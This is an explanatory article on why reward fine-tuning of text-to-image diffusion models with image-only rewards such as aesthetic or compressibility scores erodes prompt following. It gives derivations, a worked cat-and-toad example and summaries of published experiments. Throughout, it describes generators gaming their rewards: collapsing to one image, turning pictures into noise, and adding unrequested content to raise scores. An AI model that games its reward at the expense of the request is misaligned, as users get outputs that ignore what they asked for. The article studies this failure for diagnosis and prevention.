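# Why rewards that never see the prompt teach image generators to ignore it

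## How is an image generator taught to follow a prompt and then tuned to a reward?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Developers usually train the model first on a very large collection of captioned images, then train it further to raise a numerical score for something they want more of, such as attractive or harmless pictures. This second stage is called reward fine-tuning. Several common scores take only the finished picture as input, so a picture can score highly even if it shows something that isn't in the prompt. Training on such a prompt-independent reward can make the model's output depend less on the prompt, an effect called text-conditioning erosion.

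### From noise to a picture

A conditional image generator takes a prompt c and samples a picture x from p(x|c), the probability distribution over pictures given that prompt. Sampling again with the same prompt gives a different picture, and changing the prompt changes the distribution.

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, explain the idea as deliberate corruption followed by learned repair. The training program takes a real image x₀, draws random noise n, and mixes the two in proportions that depend on a step number t:

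xₜ = αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · n

At low t, xₜ is almost clean, and at the last step it is almost pure noise. A neural network takes xₜ, the step number t and the caption c, and outputs an estimate ε(xₜ, c) of the noise n. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared difference between this estimate and n.

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes it to get a rough estimate of the clean image, (xₜ − σₜ · ε(xₜ, c)) / αₜ. The sampler then mixes a slightly smaller amount of noise back into that estimate to get xₜ₋₁, and repeats. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps. Some samplers add fresh random noise at every step, while others are deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. Stable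 Diffusion, the open model used in most of the early reward experiments, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image and decodes the result at the end.

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity along a straight line between image and noise. The difference matters little here because the prompt is still an extra input to a network that the sampler calls many times.

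### Why the prompt has any effect

The caption influences the output only because training pairs each image with its own caption. The loss has no separate term for the prompt. In a very noisy picture, a brown smear might be a dog or a loaf of bread, and the best single guess under squared error is an average over the possibilities. The caption "a dog on a beach" rules most of them out, so a network that uses the caption makes smaller errors than one that ignores it. If someone shuffled the captions before training, the captions would carry no information about the images, and the network with the lowest error would ignore them.

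After this training, the images depend on the prompt, but not reliably. Lamba and colleagues attribute wrong counts and colours to the training objective, which targets likelihood rather than faithfulness to the text. Zhang and Liu (2026) report in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was given prompts for two objects in a stated spatial relation, 16% of its samples satisfied the prompt.

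Developers make up some of the shortfall at sampling time with classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During the first stage of training they replace the caption with an empty marker on a random fraction of the examples. One network thereby learns two predictions, ε(xₜ, c) with the prompt and ε(xₜ) without it. The sampler combines them at every step:

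guided prediction = w · ε(xₜ, c) + (1 − w) · ε(xₜ)

At w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and at w = 0 the prompt drops out. Above 1 the sampler extrapolates. The formula can be rearranged as ε(xₜ) + w · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)], where the term in square brackets is the prompt's contribution and w multiplies it. Ho and Salimans took the idea from an implicit classifier, which estimates how probable the prompt is given the noisy picture. Roughly, a large w pushes the sample towards pictures from which the prompt would be easy to guess. Stronger guidance improves individual samples but makes them less varied.

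Papers define w in two ways. Ho and Salimans, like Clark and colleagues, write the weights as (1 + w) and −w, so w = 0 means no guidance. The formula above follows *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), where w = 1 means no guidance. That paper's setting of w = 5 is equivalent to w = 4 in the first convention.

### The reward objective

Reward fine-tuning starts from a finished generator, the reference model, and needs no new images. The developer supplies prompts and a scoring function, and the model supplies the pictures. Black and colleagues state the goal as maximising

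J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ], with c drawn from p(c) and x drawn from p_θ(x|c)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, E for an average, and p(c) for the mix of prompts the developer picks. In their experiments on aesthetic quality, the prompts covered 45 common animals. The expression does not include the captioned pairs from the first stage, so any influence the prompt keeps over the output must come from the reward or from the weights the model started with.

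Many developers add a second term. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, warned that a model tuned on reward alone may overfit to the reward and lose more of its original skill than is warranted. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ] − β · E[ KL( p_θ(x|c) ‖ p_ref(x|c) ) ]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Here it compares the two models' image distributions for each prompt, and the KL weight β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Nobody can compute it directly for finished images, because countless denoising paths can lead to the same image. Fan and colleagues prove that it is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, and they penalise that sum. With the usual Gaussian steps of fixed width, each step's divergence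 reduces to a scaled squared distance between the two models' predictions, which is easy to calculate. Black and colleagues used no such penalty and instead chose by hand the last saved version of each model before its images began to deteriorate.

### Two routes to a higher reward

Policy-gradient methods need only a number for each picture, so the reward can be anything a program can compute, including the size of a compressed file. Black and colleagues' version, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats sampling as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action is the choice of the next, less noisy picture. The reward comes only when the scorer rates the finished image. The probability of a whole image can't feasibly be computed, but the probability of each step can be computed exactly, because each step draws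 from a Gaussian whose centre the network sets. DDPO generates a batch of pictures (256 per round in the original experiments) and normalises each score against earlier scores for the same prompt. It then adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable and those that led to low-scoring pictures less probable.

The alternative is to differentiate the reward. If the scorer is a neural network, we can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, then use the chain rule to work back through the sampler to the generator's weights. Clark and colleagues do this in DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning). They found that going back through all 50 sampling steps can make gradients explode, that using only the last few steps learns faster, and that using just one step is the most compute-efficient. On an aesthetic score, they report that DRaFT learned more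 than 200 times faster than DDPO. An earlier method, ReFL, comes from *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It stops at a random step late in denoising, jumps straight to an estimate of the clean image, scores the estimate and sends the gradient back through that single prediction. To limit overfitting, ReFL also keeps training on captioned images, which are what originally taught the generator to follow prompts. Both methods need a reward that is differentiable or has a differentiable stand-in.

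Recent practice has moved towards a group-relative form of the policy gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method for flow-matching models in *Flow-GRPO*. For each prompt, the method generates a group of images (24 in the released models) and gives each one an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ordinary flow-matching samplers are deterministic after the starting noise, which leaves too little to explore, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness at each step in a way that preserves the original distribution of images at every noise level. It also keeps the KL penalty. *DanceGRPO* (2025) applies the same principle to both diffusion and flow models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line since mid-2025. Zhang and Liu describe reinforcement learning after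 pretraining as a standard step for text-to-image flow models.

### What the reward is free to leave out

All of these methods define the reward as r(x, c), a function of the picture x and the prompt c. A function that scores the picture and ignores the prompt still fits this definition, and every algorithm above will run on it unchanged. This includes Flow-GRPO, which compares images made from the same prompt, because the scorer can rank those images without using the prompt.

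Rewards of both kinds sit side by side in the same literature, often under the same symbol.

| Reward | What produces the score | Uses the prompt? | Used for tuning by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressibility | Size of the image file after JPEG compression | No | Black and colleagues |
| LAION aesthetic score | Predicted human rating of the image | No | Black and colleagues; Clark and colleagues |
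| Description match | A vision-language model describes the image, and a text metric compares the description with the prompt | Yes | Black and colleagues |
| ImageReward | A network trained on people's rankings of images made for the same prompt | Yes | Fan and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| GenEval checks | An object detector tests the counts, colours and positions the prompt asked for | Yes | Liu and colleagues |

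Developers can also combine rewards. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a model tuned with Flow-GRPO, used one reward model for aesthetics and another for how well the image matches the text.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is the standard example of a prompt-independent reward. LAION publishes large open datasets of images with text, and Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes how the group built a scorer to find the good-looking images among them. The training data are answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" and similar ratings. The second version drew on 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and a database of 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. Its input is an embedding, a list of numbers summarising the image, from CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and texts into a shared space. Schuhmann tried networks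 with several layers, some of which had slightly lower error, and settled on a plain linear model because its rankings looked best. The whole reward is therefore a weighted sum:

r(x) = a · E(x) + b

E(x) is the CLIP embedding of the image, and a and b are fixed numbers learned from the ratings. CLIP can also embed text, but the predictor never receives any. The predictor still isn't neutral about content, because the embedding encodes what a picture shows as well as how it looks. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in the training data were mostly artwork.

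The aesthetic score is appealing as a reward because it takes little compute, is differentiable, and predicts human taste about as well as some scores that do use the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested several scorers on 6,399 pairs of images, each pair made for one prompt, and measured how often each scorer gave the higher score to the image people preferred. The aesthetic score did so 57.4% of the time, compared with 54.8% for CLIP's measure of match between image and prompt and 65.1% for ImageReward. But both images in each pair came from generators that already followed prompts to some degree, so relevance was probably a smaller part of the difference between them than it would be for arbitrary pictures. Reward fine-tuning also starts with such a generator, but the aesthetic score does nothing to keep its images relevant to the prompt. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned on this reward,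 early improvement gave way to high-scoring images that were very similar to one another.

LAION built the predictor as a filter. Schuhmann's group used it to select 600 million image–text pairs with predicted scores of 5 or higher, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained their first version on that subset. The selected images kept their captions, so the network could still lower its training loss by using the text. When the same predictor serves as the reward, the model generates the images, and they don't come with captions.

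## Why does a reward that never sees the prompt favour ignoring it?

Suppose a generator accepts only two prompts, "cat" and "toad", and can make only two pictures, one of each animal. Users send the two prompts equally often. Before reward fine-tuning, the model draws the right animal 99% of the time. The reward is an aesthetic score that gives the cat picture 7 and the toad picture 5, whatever the prompt. These numbers are made up, and a real model chooses among vastly more pictures, but this case is small enough that we can calculate the reward's effect exactly.

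Mutual information measures how much the picture depends on the prompt:

I(x; c) = H(x) − H(x|c)

H(x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which picture will appear if you don't know the prompt. H(x|c) is the average uncertainty that remains once you know it. In the example, H(x) is 1 bit because each animal appears half the time, and H(x|c) is 0.08 bits because the model draws the wrong animal once in a hundred times. So the picture carries 0.92 bits of information about the prompt, out of a possible 1.

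### The optimum without a penalty

Suppose training could set the probabilities for each prompt separately, with no limits from the network. Maximizing the reward then means choosing, for each prompt, the probabilities that give the highest average score. An average can't exceed the largest score that goes into it, and any probability on a lower-scoring picture brings it below that maximum. The best distribution for each prompt therefore puts all the probability on the highest-scoring picture, or pictures if several tie.

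Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove this as their Lemma 1:

p*(x|c) = δ(x − x*), where x* is the picture with the highest r(x, c)

The symbol δ means all the probability is at a single point. The lemma assumes nothing about the training algorithm or what the reward measures. Korbak, Perez and Buckley had made the same observation about language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022).

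Jena and colleagues use the lemma to explain why diversity collapses within a prompt. After they tuned a model on a preference score, its pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn all had much the same pose and background. If the reward is r(x), the lemma also implies that maximizing it gives the same picture for every prompt, because the score doesn't depend on c. In the example, that picture is the cat. The average score rises from 6 to 7, and the mutual information is zero.

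A reward that sees the prompt also produces a collapse, but to one picture per prompt. If the score were 7 for the picture that matched the prompt and 5 for the other, the optimum would be a cat for "cat" and a toad for "toad", and the mutual information between prompt and picture would rise to one bit.

Adding noise to the scorer doesn't change the result. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the reward network, in some runs more than 95% of it, and the images still collapsed. Jena and colleagues point out that the average over all those random versions is another fixed reward, so the lemma still applies. If none of the versions depends on the prompt, the average doesn't either. The lemma also applies to a weighted sum of several image-only scores.

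### The optimum with a KL penalty

With the penalty included, the objective for one prompt is

Σ p(x|c) · [ r(x) − β · ln( p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ) ]

where the sum runs over pictures. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the optimum a small transfer of probability from one picture to another can't bring any gain. That requires r(x) − β · ln( p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ) to have the same value for every picture. Solving for p gives

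p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of this kind, and describes the result as the original model tilted exponentially by the reward.

In practice, diffusion training penalises the sum of the step-by-step divergences instead. *PRDP*, a paper on reward fine-tuning with large prompt sets, proves that the optimum under this substitute multiplies the probability of each denoising path by exp(r/β), where r is the score of the path's final picture. Adding up the probabilities of all paths that end in the same picture gives the formula above, so the substitute doesn't change the optimum.

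The factor exp(r(x)/β) doesn't contain the prompt c, so it multiplies the odds of the cat picture by the same amount under both prompts. That amount is exp(2/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 1 and about 2,981 at β = 0.25. Under "toad", the reference model's odds of drawing a cat are 1 to 99. At β = 0.25 they become 2,981 to 99, or about 30 to 1.

| KL weight β | Cats drawn for "toad" | Right animal, both prompts | Average score | Mutual information |
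| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 1% | 99% | 6.00 | 0.92 bits |
| 1 | 7% | 96% | 6.07 | 0.81 bits |
| 0.5 | 36% | 82% | 6.36 | 0.44 bits |
| 0.435 | 50% | 75% | 6.50 | 0.31 bits |
| 0.25 | 97% | 52% | 6.97 | 0.016 bits |
| No penalty | 100% | 50% | 7.00 | 0 bits |

Fine-tuning reduces accuracy on only one prompt. For "cat", accuracy rises from 99% to more than 99.8% in every tuned row, so a developer who tested only on subjects that score highly would conclude that fine-tuning had improved prompt alignment.

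At β = 0.25, moving from 1% cats to 97% cats under "toad" raises the average score for that prompt by 1.92. The KL divergence of the move is 4.32, which multiplied by β gives a penalty of 1.08, less than the gain. At β = 1, the penalty for the same move would be 4.32, more than the gain, and the optimum is only 7% cats.

### The switching point

Under "toad", the log-odds of a cat over a toad are −ln 99 + 2/β, or −4.6 + 2/β. They reach zero when

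β = score gap / log-odds = 2 / 4.6 = 0.435

Below this value, a request for a toad usually produces a cat. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition for any two outputs of a model. In a small simulation, two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference model. The formula predicts that the model's preference between them switches at β = 0.132, and the trained model's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

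The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. If the two pictures differed by 0.2 points rather than 2, the switching point would fall to 0.0435. The effect also depends on how reliably the reference model follows the prompt, but this enters through a logarithm. Raising the match rate from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the log-odds, so the switching point falls from 0.435 to 0.217. A detail that the reference model gets right 80% of the time has log-odds of 1.4, so a score gap of 2 outweighs it at any β below 1.44. If score gaps are similar, the trained model should therefore ignore requested counts and spatial positions under penalties that would still protect the main subject.

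Nothing sudden happens at the switching point itself. The mutual information has already fallen by two thirds when β gets there.

Real pictures vary continuously, so the reward can pull every subject towards a common look as well as swap one subject for another. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) solves a simple case in which the reference model's outputs form bell-shaped clusters of width σ₀, and the reward falls with squared distance from a target point. The optimum moves each cluster's centre towards the target by a fraction σ₀² / (σ₀² + τ²) of the distance, where τ² = β/2 if the reward has weight 1. If each cluster belongs to a different prompt, the distance between any two prompts' clusters halves at β = 2σ₀². The clusters also get narrower, so the separation measured in cluster widths shrinks less, to 71% of its original value. As β approaches zero, all the clusters meet at the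 target.

### The text signal is outweighed, not erased

Dividing the optimum for one prompt by the optimum for the other cancels the reward:

p*(x|cat) / p*(x|toad) = [ p_ref(x|cat) / p_ref(x|toad) ] · Z(toad) / Z(cat)

The last factor is the same for every picture. In the reference model, the odds of a cat over a toad are 99 to 1 under "cat" and 1 to 99 under "toad", so changing the prompt changes the odds by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. At β = 0.25, the odds are about 295,000 to 1 under "cat" and 30 to 1 under "toad", so changing the prompt still changes them by a factor of 9,801.

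Mutual information falls anyway because it is an average over the pictures the model makes. At β = 0.25, more than 98% of them are cats, and a cat is almost equally likely under either prompt. A toad picture identifies its prompt much better than before tuning, at odds of about 9,500 to 1, but toads are too rare to keep the average up.

With the KL penalty, the toads never disappear altogether. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability, the KL-regularised optimum does too. Someone who knew r and β could undo the tuning by multiplying each probability by exp(−r(x)/β) and renormalising. Without the penalty, the optimum gives toads a probability of exactly zero, so rescaling can't bring them back.

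### What shared weights and finite training change

The formula assumes that training can adjust each prompt's distribution separately. In a real generator, all the prompts share one set of weights, so an update for one prompt also changes the output for others. Black and colleagues trained a generator for aesthetic quality on prompts for 45 animals and found that scores also rose for 38 other animals and, to a lesser extent, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs.

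Such transfer can help the model follow prompts if the reward depends on the prompt. When the same team rewarded images for matching their prompts, the original model had never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone had no success to reinforce. The model improved on it only because of what it learned from other prompts. With r(x), however, the highest-scoring picture is the same for "cat" and "toad", so one change applied regardless of the prompt can raise the score for both. The reward does nothing to preserve the weights that turn different words into different animals. If an update weakens them, the factor of 9,801 shrinks, and removing the tilt no longer brings back the toads, whereas at the exact optimum it always would.

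A KL penalty resists such damage, but it may not steer a limited network to the exact optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The exact optimum spreads over many valid answers and may be out of reach, whereas a model can easily learn to repeat one valid answer. The paper therefore predicts that, at small β, models will drift towards producing nearly a single output. This prediction is qualitative and hasn't been shown to hold for image generators with graded scores. Restricting the network doesn't prevent collapse, since Jena and colleagues saw a severe loss of diversity even when they trained only a small set of added weights.

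Stopping early limits the harm, though the rate of change can mislead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training without a penalty in an idealised setting where each outcome has its own adjustable parameter. They show that

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where a is an outcome's score minus the current average. Let p be the share of cats under "toad". The cat's advantage is 2(1 − p) and the toad's is −2p, so the log-odds of a cat grow at a rate of 4p(1 − p). That is 0.04 when cats make up 1% of the pictures and 1 when they make up half, about 25 times faster. Integrating the equation shows that nearly nine tenths of the time needed to go from 1% to 50% passes before the share reaches 10%. A developer who checks prompt alignment early in such a run would see very little wrong.

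### Indifference and incentive

An image-only reward gives the toad picture 5 whether the user asked for a toad or a cat, so one might object that it can't favour mismatched pictures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards in general as lossy compression, in which different behaviours receive the same score, so training can't distinguish them. On that description, an image-only reward would not push the model towards ignoring the prompt.

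This is correct when the top scores are tied across subjects. Suppose the toad picture also scored 7. Jena and colleagues prove that any division of the probability among the highest-scoring pictures is optimal, and the division need not be the same for each prompt. A model that always draws the right animal earns 7, and so does one that draws only cats. Any positive β breaks the tie in favour of the original behaviour, because outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, as GX-Chen and colleagues show. The mutual information stays at 0.92 bits however small β is.

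Training without a penalty might strengthen the prompt's influence when the two animals' rewards are tied. If there is a third, worse picture, both animals have a positive advantage, and by Sinha and colleagues' equation the more probable one gains faster, which under "toad" is the toad. Sinha and colleagues saw a related effect on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, where group-relative training put most of its probability on one. With shared weights, though, training could favour the same animal for every prompt, which would weaken the prompt's influence.

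The objection fails when some subjects can score higher than others. Strictly, the reward in the example favours cats, but when the prompt is "toad", the model can only produce a cat by ignoring the prompt. The incentive to ignore the prompt therefore varies with the prompt. It is absent when the user already asks for what the scorer rates highest, and strongest when the best picture that fits the prompt scores far below the best picture overall. If the reward is for small file size, a plain grey rectangle scores higher than almost any picture of anything, so the incentive is strong for nearly every prompt.

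Learned scorers do seem to score some subjects higher than others. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a preference model that gave higher scores to images with people in them, and the generator trained on it occasionally added people the prompt hadn't mentioned. The generator also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't call for realism. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained a generator on HPS, a human-preference score that favours attractive images. Its aesthetic scores rose while compositional correctness and consistency with the prompt fell. HPS does take the prompt as an input, so this is indirect evidence, but it suggests that a generator can raise its score by making images more attractive at the expense of accurate composition.

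An approximate tie may not be close enough. In the example, a gap of 0.046 points reaches the switching point at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 between two equally probable outputs makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. A scorer that saturates, giving every acceptable picture nearly the same top score, comes closer to a true tie.

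The reward can also favour one subject when both have the same average score. Suppose the scores for cat and toad pictures both follow a bell curve with a mean of 5, but the standard deviation is 1 for cats and 0.5 for toads. The tilt then favours cats by a factor of exp(0.375/β²), which outweighs the reference model's 99-to-1 odds in favour of toads once β falls below 0.29. This happens because, at a low β, the few highest-scoring pictures of each subject affect the tilt much more than the average one.

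### Comparing pictures only within a prompt

A second objection is that DDPO and Flow-GRPO normalise scores by prompt, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. A toad picture is then compared only with other pictures made for "toad", so it no longer matters that cat pictures tend to score higher.

Normalisation does remove the differences between prompts. Before tuning, pictures for "cat" average 6.98 and pictures for "toad" 5.02. Against a common average, almost every toad would count as a failure and almost every cat as a success, regardless of how well the model handled either request. Subtracting each prompt's own mean corrects this. Black and colleagues compare the step to a value baseline, a standard device in reinforcement learning that makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The step doesn't change the optimum either, because subtracting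 m(c) from all the scores for a prompt multiplies every term by the same exp(−m(c)/β), which Z(c) absorbs, so every row of the table stays the same.

Off-prompt pictures are scored against the on-prompt pictures in the same group. If the model makes 24 pictures for "toad", there is a 21% chance that at least one is a cat. In a group with exactly one cat, the mean score is 5.08 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so the cat's advantage is +4.8 and each toad's is −0.2. Training on this group makes the model more likely to draw a cat when asked for a toad. The other 79% of groups contain only toads, and in a realistic model, training on those groups would favour better-looking toads, as the developer intended.

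Dividing by the standard deviation can make matters worse. In a group with only two distinct scores, the size of the gap cancels out, so a cat that scored just 0.02 points higher would receive the same +4.8. Scores for real toad pictures also vary, so the advantage depends on the gap relative to that spread. A slight bias towards one subject can still become a strong push when a prompt's own pictures all score about the same. The division has the same effect as lowering β for that prompt. Under "toad", the reference model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If that stayed fixed, the switching point would rise from 0.435 to about 2.2, but the spread grows as cats become more common.

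*PRDP* gives a more general argument. Its method uses only differences in score between images made for the same prompt. It trains the model so that the images' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, differ by the score difference divided by β. The paper proves that this holds for every pair and every prompt exactly when the model equals the tilted optimum, so comparisons within prompts are enough to produce the whole effect.

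Normalising by prompt stabilises training. In *PRDP*'s tests with 45 animal prompts and a preference reward, DDPO became unstable without it. With about 100,000 prompts, each one came up only around five times in 1,000 rounds of training, too rarely to estimate its average, and DDPO failed to improve the reward steadily. With the LAION aesthetic score as the reward, DDPO ended up producing similar images for all 45 animal prompts, even though normalisation by prompt was presumably on, since it is DDPO's default.

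## What happened when image generators were trained on image-only rewards?

The cleanest experiment is in the supplement to *PRDP*. It was designed to test the KL penalty, but it also isolates the effect of an image-only reward, because the LAION aesthetic score was the only reward used in training.

The reference model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the prompts were the names of the 45 common animals that Black and colleagues had used. Training ran for 250 epochs, and the aesthetic predictor scored 512 new images in each, for a total of 128,000. One model was trained with DDPO and no penalty, and three with the paper's own method, also called PRDP, at KL weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Each finished model then made 64 images for each prompt.

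Two other scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, served as checks. They are versions of CLIP that their developers fine-tuned on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. Both take the prompt as an input, and neither was used in training.

| Model | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
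| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO raised the average aesthetic score by about four points, to 9.52, close to the top of the 1-to-10 scale. *PRDP* reports that the resulting model ignored the prompt and made similar images for every animal. The paper's own method had the same problem at β = 0.1, with an even higher aesthetic score. This makes it less likely that the problem came from a poor implementation of DDPO, which the paper presents as the weaker competitor.

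At β = 10 the aesthetic score still rose by 1.96 points, nearly half of DDPO's gain, and both check scores finished slightly above where they started. These values of β are on a different scale from those in the two-animal example, because the published training code averages log-probabilities over the 50 denoising steps, while the formula for the tilted optimum sums them. A β of 10 in the code therefore corresponds to at most 0.2 in the formula.

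A model that ignored its prompts kept 93% of the reference model's HPSv2 score, but a 7% fall is large because HPSv2 varies little even between quite different generators. On another set of prompts, Clark and colleagues list an average of 0.2695 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.2773 for an early release of its successor, SDXL. DDPO's fall of 0.0207 is more than twice that difference.

### Style goes first, then the subject

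Other runs show the intermediate stages more clearly. In the aesthetic run by Black and colleagues, natural-looking pictures of animals turned into artistic drawings of animals. When DDPO was used to reward small file sizes, the model removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. Clark and colleagues trained on a similar reward by differentiating it and also got smooth subjects on plain, single-colour backgrounds.

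Training first changed details that the prompt left open. The prompt "cat" doesn't specify whether the image is a photograph or a painting, or what is behind the cat. The reference model already makes some pictures of each kind, so changing these details takes a much weaker tilt toward the reward than replacing the cat does.

With more training, the images can also lose the prompt's subject. Clark and colleagues saw similar, high-scoring images at the end of their aesthetic runs, in a setup with 2,000 training steps and four images per step. That is far fewer images than DDPO used in the *PRDP* experiment, as expected from a method that differentiates the reward.

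Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, saw the fastest collapse. When they sent the reward's gradient back through every sampling step, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was making the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They don't say which reward produced this, and it may not have been an image-only run, because their experiments used HPSv2 as well as the aesthetic score. They avoided the collapse by sending the gradient back through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50.

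Clark and colleagues also switched off the newly trained weights during parts of sampling and found that the early steps mostly settle the picture's content, while the later ones settle fine detail. Their results give little reason to expect that training through only the last step would protect the subject. Weights trained this way still affected the whole sampling process, and the images changed substantially only if those weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

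The most extreme result came from rewarding large files, a reward Black and colleagues call incompressibility. DDPO first added sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which JPEG compresses badly. Eventually the images lost all recognisable content and became noise. Using a broad set of prompts, covering 398 animals, did not prevent this. Clark and colleagues show what may be an intermediate stage under a similar reward. Their image is covered in strong texture and shows a recognisable octopus with more than eight arms.

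The noise images also show that a model can ignore its prompt without producing the same image each time. Two patches of random noise differ at almost every pixel, so a pixel-based measure of variety would be high for this model, even though nothing visible in its images indicates which animal the user requested.

### Attempts to restore variety

After dropout in the aesthetic classifier failed to stop the collapse, Clark and colleagues added a term to the reward for dissimilarity between images in the same training batch. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computation, so they matched each batch with itself in reverse order, which gives half as many pairs as there are images. They tried measuring dissimilarity by the distance between pixel values and by LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look to a person. Neither worked well. A large weight on LPIPS made the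 images more varied, but they scored lower on aesthetics and looked overly stylised.

Even if the term had worked as intended, it might not have restored the influence of the prompt. Clark and colleagues wanted images to vary with both the prompt and the starting noise, but the term rewards variation from either one. A model could satisfy it by drawing a random animal each time, regardless of the prompt. H(x) and H(x|c) would then rise equally, and the mutual information would stay at zero.

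Scaling back the trained weights worked better. In *You Only Look One Step*, Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with prompts of the form "a painting of a cat". The model lost variety, most noticeably under this reward. Because they had frozen the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, they could move the model partway back to its original state by multiplying the added weights by a factor below 1. This reduced the loss of variety. They didn't measure prompt alignment, so it is unclear how much of the prompt's influence was lost or restored.

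### Runs in which the subject survived

There is also evidence that an image-only reward can leave the subject intact. The subjects are still recognisable in the samples that Black and colleagues published from their aesthetic model, even when they are animals or household objects that weren't in the training prompts.

However, the samples are weak evidence about longer training because they come from the hand-picked checkpoints. The rise in aesthetic scores on unseen prompts is no better as evidence, because a model that drew the same beautiful picture for every prompt would also score well.

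Differences in score between sets of prompts are more informative, since a model that ignored its prompt would get the same average on all of them. The smaller rise for household objects in Black and colleagues' run is one such difference. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared training animals with new ones after 100 epochs of training on the aesthetic score. Their method averaged 8.94 on the training animals and 8.71 on the new ones, while DDPO averaged 7.18 and 6.82. If those gaps are larger than sampling error, the pictures still depended on the prompt in some way, though possibly in their composition or colours and not in the animal shown.

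The length of training probably explains much of the disagreement between these results and *PRDP*'s. Clark and colleagues found that the original DDPO paper's aesthetic results came from a faulty implementation of the reward. Black's team reran the experiment for them, and the corrected run reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. The DDPO run in *PRDP* used two and a half times as many scored images and finished about two points higher. Because of the bug, the original paper's aesthetic scores, including those on unseen prompts, may not be comparable with later ones. Measuring prompt alignment at regular intervals through one long run would show when the prompt's subject starts to disappear from the images.

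### Telling erosion from other damage

Papers use "collapse", "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" for several kinds of damage, only some of which involve the prompt. Two comparisons help to separate them. One varies the starting noise for a fixed prompt, and the other varies the prompt for fixed starting noise.

| Type of damage | Same prompt, new noise | New prompt, same noise | Can a judge still identify the prompt? |
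| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-conditioning erosion | Pictures may or may not vary | Pictures differ less than they did before tuning | Less often, and in the worst case only by chance |
| Diversity collapse within a prompt | Nearly the same picture | A different subject | Yes |
| Style shift | Varied pictures in the new style | A different subject in the new style | Yes, unless the prompts differ only in style |
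| Artefacts | Varied pictures with similar flaws | A different subject with similar flaws | Yes, until the flaws hide the subject |

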